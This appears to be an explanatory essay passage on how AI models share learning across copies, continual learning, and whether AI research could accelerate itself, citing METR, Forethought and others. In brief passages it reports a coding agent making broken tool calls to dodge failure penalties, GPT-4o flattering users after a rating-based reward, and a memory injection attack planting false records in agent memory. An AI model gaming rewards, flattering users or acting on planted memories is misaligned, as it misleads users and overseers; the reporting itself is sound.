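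new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, one of the weights might be 0.50 in each of four copies, with gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 every copy changes the weight to 0.48. The third copy's text alone would have raised it to 0.51, but the other three outweigh it. All four copies are now identical again and ready for the next batch.

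One much faster machine that processed all four batches would end up with the same weights, so this kind of sharing is more like one model reading very quickly than a thousand minds comparing experiences. It is still essential, because no single chip could process trillions of tokens in a few months.

Extra copies help less and less. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of steps a model needs is roughly

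S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B),

where B is the amount of data in each step and B_crit is a "critical" amount that depends on the task. When B equals B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. With ten times as many copies it takes 1.1 times the minimum, so ten times the hardware makes training only 1.8 times as fast. By then the average gradient already points in nearly the right direction, and more copies mostly confirm it.

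### Training in distant data centres

Averaging after every step requires fast links, and one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way across several data centres in 2023, using its own high-speed network to connect them.

DiLoCo, a method that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, needs far less communication. Each copy trains alone for H steps and then works out how far its weights have moved:

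Δ = weights at the last synchronisation − weights now.

A central program averages these differences and applies the result with momentum, so the shared weights also keep moving partly in the direction of earlier updates. All the copies then continue from the new shared weights. The method cuts communication by a factor of about H. In the first experiments, eight copies synchronised every 500 steps and did as well as ordinary training, though the models had at most 400 million weights.

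In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the need for copies to wait for each other. They divided the model into 24 pieces and synchronised one piece at each step, merging the versions from whichever copies were ready. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens using eight copies, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. Models with up to 9 billion weights also did about as well as with ordinary training.

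The method also handles hardware failures better. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed every 26 seconds. The decoupled system still spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue without the broken chips.

Quality can fall if the copies get too far out of sync. In a test on chips of different speeds, the central program merged updates as soon as a single copy was ready. The average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more copies raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

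Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At 16 bits per weight, sending the whole model once over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds, which would be far too slow to do after every training step.

A larger run in 2026 used computers that independent participants connected over the internet. Their model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Its training took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. It's therefore uncertain whether rare synchronisation would reduce the quality of frontier models, though Douillard and colleagues report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get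 larger.

### What deployed copies learn

Once training ends, this sharing normally stops. Developers fix the weights and load the same ones for every user. A copy that finds out why a company's software crashes can use the discovery for the rest of that conversation, because the text is still in its working memory. Other copies and new conversations don't have access to it. Hinton's argument describes training well, but most models in use don't automatically share what they learn. Developers have three main ways to carry experience from one copy to the rest.

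The first is to save conversations and train a later model on the useful ones. This usually takes months for a general-purpose model, but it can be much faster for a product with a simple measure of success. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes training this model by rewarding suggestions that users accept and penalising those they reject. Cursor can release a new version, collect reactions and train the next one within a few hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

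In 2026 Cursor extended the method to its coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. The engineers had been discarding attempts with incorrect tool calls, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

Copies can also share what they learn by writing notes that other copies read. Coding agents, for example, often start by reading a file of instructions and lessons about the project. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes a system that adds short lessons to a shared set of notes after each task. On a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, these notes raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% without changing its weights.

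How an agent edits its notes can greatly affect its accuracy. In one of the team's tests, a model that rewrote all its notes at each update had accumulated 18,282 tokens of notes and reached 66.7% accuracy. Its next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

Notes take effect immediately, people can read and correct them, and copies of different models can use them. But a copy has to process the notes every time it uses them, and some skills are hard to put into words. Genewein and colleagues expect that sharing experience could eventually make AI culture develop much faster than human culture, which is limited by how much people can convey through language. Shared notes have the same limitation, though models read much faster than people.

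The third way, continual learning, means updating a model's weights as it gains experience. It's the closest to what Hinton describes, and the least mature. One difficulty is that a model barely learns a fact it has seen only once or twice. In the rewriting experiment described earlier, Yang had to expand 1.3 million tokens of text into about 455 million to raise a model's accuracy from about 39% to 56% on questions about the texts, answered without access to them.

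*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, trained a model to write its own training material and update its weights on that material. The model answered 47.0% of questions about a new passage correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it forgot earlier ones.

Continual learning works better when a computer can score the results. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, describes a method that lets a model keep training while it works on a single hard problem. The method slightly improved the best known bound for an old problem posed by Paul Erdős and produced faster programs for graphics chips. Because the goal is one excellent solution, the method isn't designed to keep the model good at everything else.

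### Forgetting old skills

A network stores many skills in the same weights, and a gradient from new text doesn't indicate which old skills a change will damage. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost most of what it had learned about adding one.

Modern models also lose old knowledge when they learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues at Meta trained a model on new facts and then tested its general knowledge. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts just as well, and its general knowledge score fell by 11%.

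Developers can also mix old training data with the new, or retrain the model on its old skills. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested both on a model trained on a company's internal documents. Training on the documents alone lowered the model's instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. With ordinary conversations mixed in, the score fell only to 79%, and further training with an earlier version of the model as the teacher raised it to 83%. The model kept most of its new knowledge.

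*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a way to use a model as its own teacher. One copy gets a worked example, and a second copy, which doesn't, is trained to answer more like the first. In their experiments, a model learned several skills in a row this way without losing the earlier ones. If this works at scale, developers could use it to train lessons from notes into a model's weights. The tests so far cover a handful of skills, but a widely used model would have to absorb new lessons every day for years.

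### Copies that have drifted apart

Averaging the copies' weights works only while each weight does the same job in every copy. Two networks can carry out the same calculation with their internal units in different orders. If a unit responds to dates in one copy and to names in the other, averaging the two versions produces a unit that does neither job well. Copies that start from the same trained weights keep the same arrangement for a while, so they can train separately for hundreds of steps and still be merged.

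The longer copies of a model train apart, the worse the merged model gets, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. Small errors in communication also add up. In one of Reddy's simulations, each copy of a tiny network received a slightly different version of every update. The network's loss was 0.8% higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds of synchronisation, and 28.6% higher after 640. Sending every copy the exact weights once every ten rounds cut the increase after 640 rounds to 0.9%.

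However, copies don't have to match perfectly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronisation with an approximate kind that uses fewer resources and keeps disagreement between copies low. Its results are comparable to DiLoCo's, and in some cases nearly identical. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight specialised versions of the same model and found that larger models were easier to merge.

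Those were only eight versions with a common starting point, not thousands of copies that had each spent a year in a different job. If copies have become too different to average, developers can train one model on the outputs or records of all the others. This is slower than averaging, but they need to do it only once because they can then copy the trained model as often as they like.

### Private data and shared mistakes

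Much of the most useful experience that copies could share involves data that belongs to someone else. A copy that works in a hospital sees medical records, and one that works in a law firm sees privileged documents. AI companies generally promise not to train on business customers' data by default. In 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats, but the change didn't apply to business customers.

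Copies can share weight changes instead of records, but those changes can still reveal the data. Federated learning, from which DiLoCo developed, shares updates this way. For example, a model on a phone can train on what the owner types, and the phone sends back only the updates. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from gradients alone.

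A stronger protection is to limit how much any one example can change the model and then add random noise. Google used this approach for VaultGemma, a billion-weight model released in 2025. Google said the model was about as useful as models from roughly five years earlier that had no such protection. That is a large loss of usefulness, though it may shrink as methods improve. A customer can also let copies share lessons only within its own organisation, which avoids most of the privacy problem but leaves the copies with far fewer lessons to share.

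Sharing also spreads mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and it began to flatter users and praise obviously bad ideas. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT at the time, so a flaw in one set of weights affected a huge number of conversations. Because OpenAI controlled the weights centrally, it could restore the earlier version within days, faster than anyone could correct a bad idea held by millions of people. Developers can reduce the danger by trying an update on a small share of users first, but this works only for problems that show up early.

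Shared notes are easier to corrupt, because an attacker doesn't need access to training. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong et al., 2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant misleading records in an agent's memory just by sending it carefully worded questions. The agent then relied on those records when it answered other people. An operator can check who wrote a note before sharing it, but it's harder to tell whether a plausible lesson is true.

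### Learning to act from another agent's records

Genewein and colleagues point out that records of another agent's behaviour may not contain enough information to learn how to act. They cite *Shaking the foundations* (2021), in which Pedro Ortega and colleagues explain how training on such records can produce delusions.

For example, a technician might learn by phone which of two servers has failed and restart it. The log records the restart but not the call. A model trained on many such logs learns that technicians always restart the broken server. When the model has to act without the phone call, it picks a server at random and treats its own choice as evidence that this server was the broken one. It may then report that it has fixed the problem.

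This is less of a problem between copies of the same model, because developers can save all of the first copy's inputs. But even complete records mostly show situations that a competent agent gets into. A learner that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation the records don't cover, where it's more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected harm from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long could lead to a hundred times as much harm.

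The usual remedy is to let the learner practise the task, with a teacher or an automatic score correcting it in the situations it actually reaches. In Lu's distillation method, the teacher grades every token of the learner's own answers. Practice is easy to arrange for a programming task that a computer can restart thousands of times. It's much harder to arrange for a delicate negotiation or a surgical operation, where the learner can't safely repeat its mistakes.

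## AI systems doing AI research

Human researchers found nearly all of the efficiency gains described so far, but AI systems now do a growing part of that work. If they eventually do all of it, every improvement in AI will also improve the systems looking for the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a version of it in which progress keeps getting faster.

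Most of the debate is about software. AI can also help design chips, but a chip factory takes years to build, while a better training method can go into use within weeks. So the usual question is whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with a fixed stock of chips.

### A model of the loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder because the first papers used up the easy ideas. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half if it takes three papers, but they need three months if it takes six.

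If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings come faster and faster. If each needs three times as many, they take two months, three months, four and a half months and so on, and progress slows. The threshold is a factor of two, where the work gets harder exactly as fast as the workforce grows.

Economists write the same idea as

growth rate of A = c × L^a × A^(−b).

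A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, L grows as companies hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling the efficiency A doubles the number of AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), so progress speeds up only if a is larger than b, which means the returns to research, r = a/b, exceed 1. In steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

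Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. If b = 1, this factor is 0.87 when a = 1.2 and 1.23 when a = 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take just under six months when a = 1.2 and about two and a half years when a = 0.7.

The faster case would also fit infinitely many doublings into less than eight months. That can't happen, so r must fall below 1 at some point as the software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

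r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Forethought sets a = 1 and b = 1/r, so with r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, instead of 23%. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, the software improves about 30-fold within a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the present yearly improvement in leading systems from software and hardware combined.

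### Estimates of the returns to research

The formula also applies to human research, so economists can estimate r from the past by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in effort. Forethought collected estimates that Epoch AI made for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
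| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition because it is the closest of these to frontier AI. The estimate of r for image recognition runs from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, so even the best case in the table doesn't rule out a fizzle. Forethought reports that Epoch AI's preliminary internal analysis suggests r is at least as high for language models.

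These estimates use the number of researchers in a field as the measure of effort, although their average skill may have changed. They also measure the computation needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can support depends on the computation needed to run each one. The estimates also leave out improvements that let a system do something new. Forethought thinks such improvements have mattered much more than efficiency, which would make the true r higher than estimated.

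For language models, even the growth in efficiency is uncertain. The estimates discussed earlier include yearly gains of 1.9-fold, found in tests on small models, as well as threefold and tenfold. If research effort doubled every year, these gains would give r values of 0.93, 1.6 and 3.3 respectively, the first below the threshold and the other two above it.

Sceptics often point to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start of that period. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not increased.

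This shows that b is greater than zero, which both sides already assume. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was around 5. For the whole economy, the four economists' estimates imply an r of about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but progress in a feedback loop would accelerate with the returns of chip research and slow down with those of the whole economy. Most estimates for AI and computing fall between these two values and close to 1, the threshold between these outcomes.

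### The need for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models and comparing them. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same computing power. How much this slows them down depends on how well they can replace experiments with thinking, for example by choosing better experiments so that they need fewer.

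Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computation K and labour L have equal weight, the total research input is

R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ = 1 this becomes √(K × L). With K held constant, more labour has these effects:

| σ | Research input with 10× the labour | With 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
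| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute (σ) is 0.5, the research input could at most double, however many AI researchers were added, so an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips would be impossible.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computation, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic estimate was well above 1, which means that labour can easily replace computation. Their second estimate was close to zero. It assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so a given number of chips can run fewer of them each year. The data cover only four companies over a decade and can't show which assumption is right.

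Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Suppose that σ = 1 and that labour and computation grew equally fast in the past. If only labour grows from now on, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7. But better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, as Forethought points out. If researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same ability, the same chips will run more tests as efficiency rises, and r returns to 1.4. If they have to test each idea on a model close to the newest and largest, most of this benefit disappears.

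Many changes that work in small models fail in large ones, as researchers found while pretraining GPT-4.5. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations each, so labs may be able to run more experiments close to frontier size than Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version implies.

Training a new model also takes time, often months. Even if AI systems doing research found a better method every week, they would still have to wait for each new generation of AI to be trained. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten training runs too, so the wait would slow the cycle of AI improving AI but not necessarily stop it.

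### How much research AI can do

OpenAI has estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

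Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on these real tasks than on the tidier tasks in METR's original set. The trend is hard to interpret precisely, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

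In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

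*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their spending on agents from about $1,000 a day each to more than $7,000 over the summer. By November, some were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Patel also reports that Claude led more than 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February.

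None of these figures measures the value of the work. An agent may write twice as much code as a person for the same result, and researchers who can get code with almost no effort will ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves.

Deciding which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

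With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the 60% result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The experts also disagree, and a safety proposal may be harder to judge than an idea for faster training. But there is no sign in the test results that research judgement has improved along with coding. METR did find that models had improved at designing AI evaluations, though its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

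Patel thinks judgement matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts and ways of understanding, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can find profound new fields of mathematics. But Patel argues that persistence and wide knowledge, which current models already have, can produce many better training recipes. His example is the Transformer. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since its central idea was already in use.

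This makes sense for improvements that a small experiment can confirm. But while checking a Lean proof takes almost no computation, testing a training method may take thousands of chips. The more computation each test takes, the more it matters which ideas researchers choose to test, and the evidence for AI's ability is weakest in making that choice.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Surveys and task counts can't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question inside a leading company.

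Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, and saw forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

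METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmarks behind the index are also close to saturation.

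Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. The scores for unreleased internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Another possible explanation is that other developers have accelerated less.

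METR guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

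Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

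METR disclosed possible influences on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split.

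The 80% figure is the hardest part for outsiders to assess, because another explanation fits much of the public record. Anthropic may have sped up in late 2025 by scaling up the training behind reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to an earlier acceleration. METR saw data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, which is a good reason to take the estimate seriously. But the size of AI's share is still METR's judgement, and nobody has published the data needed to reproduce it.

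Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

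Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

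### From faster progress to a tenfold gain in labour

To double the overall pace of progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

If physical computation keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in the growth of effective compute has to come from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra estimates that efficiency must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that physical computation grows 3.75-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. With those figures, efficiency would have to grow about 3.2 times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, to double the combined rate.

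Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour (L) and computation (K) matter equally and combine as √(K × L), the σ = 1 case. If computation stays fixed, tripling research output then requires nine times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty, she considers a two- to threefold increase in output, which requires four to nine times as much labour.

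Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the model, the steady growth rate of efficiency is r times the growth rate of research effort, so sustaining faster progress requires effort to grow faster. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double speed. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, the present gain in labour is roughly tenfold.

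She compares this with researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because large teams lose time to coordination and duplicate work. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, but this provides only limited support for her figure. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing, among other problems, and METR's previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

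The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. If the true speed-up is METR's 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone multiplies progress by about 1.3. With Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, efficiency would then have to grow 1.7 times as fast, and labour would need to rise only about threefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The conclusion also depends on σ. With labour and computation weighted equally and σ = 0.5, extra labour alone could never triple research output. If METR's main estimate is right, experiments must then be less of a bottleneck than σ = 0.5 implies.

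Cotra then reasons that better AI will speed up researchers further, so they will improve AI sooner. Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that the gains from AI labour will continue to exceed the growing difficulty of research, and a single year at double speed isn't enough evidence to establish that.

### Forecasts for 2027 and the case against an explosion

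The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters predict the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human research team in the world. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

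Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
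| Extrapolating staff reports of productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is also the most questionable. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this much speed-up by November below 4%. Filtering keeps only the few simulated futures in which progress was fast enough, and in those a superhuman AI researcher arrives within months. But a result that surprising should also raise doubts about the measurement and the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

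Most of the simpler methods don't assume further acceleration from automation, so they could be right even if r is below 1. But they assume recent trends will continue, and they use overlapping evidence, mostly from one company.

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the writer and technologist Ramez Naam calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion. In his view, real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and developers need exponentially more resources just to maintain the current rate of progress. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

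Naam published this on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. He argued partly that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate and the later evidence that pretraining loss fell faster both count against that claim, though neither shows that progress is running away. His argument about diminishing returns is less affected, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were still growing while METR measured its progress. We can't infer from a doubled pace what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

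| | Cotra | Lifland and colleagues | Naam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 6 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 27 September 2026 |
| Estimate of AI's effect | About 10 times the research labour | 1.7 times the overall pace | A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself |
| What comes next | Possibly superintelligence within a year | Superhuman AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Fast progress without an explosion |
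| Assumption that matters most | Better AI keeps multiplying research labour | Recent trends at Anthropic continue | The measured loop is a good guide to later ones |

These estimates answer different questions, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Progress can double while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, as long as companies keep adding chips. The loop can also get stronger or weaker as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose r is 1.4, but doubling AI's efficiency today raises total research effort by only 10%, because people still do the slowest parts. A 10% increase is about 0.14 of a doubling, so the loop's strength is 1.4 × 0.14, or about 0.19, roughly a fifth of what it needs to sustain itself. If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would double the effort, and the loop's strength would be 1.4, enough for progress to accelerate.

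Naam asked about fully automated research, but his data came from a time when people still did much of it. Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect the remaining human bottlenecks to shrink quickly. They could be wrong if judgement proves hard to automate, or if experiments at the scale of the largest models remain necessary. If r is below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last once the supply of chips stopped growing, even without human bottlenecks.

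Another year of index scores won't settle the matter unless companies also disclose their inputs. If Anthropic's progress doubled again, outsiders would need to know how much its computing power for experiments had grown, and how much of the progress came from ideas that AI had found. A steady twofold pace could mean either that AI's contribution had stopped growing and new chips were making up for ideas becoming harder to find, or that AI's contribution was growing just fast enough to offset that difficulty.

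## Limits that greater intelligence does not remove

Even if AI speeds up its own development for years, it will run into limits. Some problems have no general method of solution, and some answers depend on experiments that nobody can speed up. How much these limits matter depends partly on how far they are above human ability.

### The top of the scale

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence implies a highest possible score. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. The environment can be a game, a maze or a market, as long as a computer program could in principle simulate it. The score of an agent π is

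Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all such environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count most. One that needs a program 20 bits longer counts about a millionth as much. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it plays chess superbly and can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would beat it.

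The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and drops those that its observations contradict. After it observes 2, 4, 6, 8, a complicated polynomial whose next value is 58 would remain a hypothesis, but with far less weight than "add two". AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining hypotheses.

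AIXI would be far better than people even at some tasks that are simple to describe. For example, a short program can multiply two 300-digit primes and reward any agent that recovers them from the product. No person or existing computer can factor such a product, but AIXI could, because its definition puts no limit on computation.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which programs ever finish, and no program can determine that for every program. Computers can approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear gains.

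The theory proves that this scale has a top and that no agent can do better on average. It doesn't show where people are on the scale or how close to the top a real machine could get. Genewein and colleagues think the theory gives some support to current methods, because a model that learns to predict a huge and varied body of text roughly approximates how AIXI predicts, but they call this argument incomplete.

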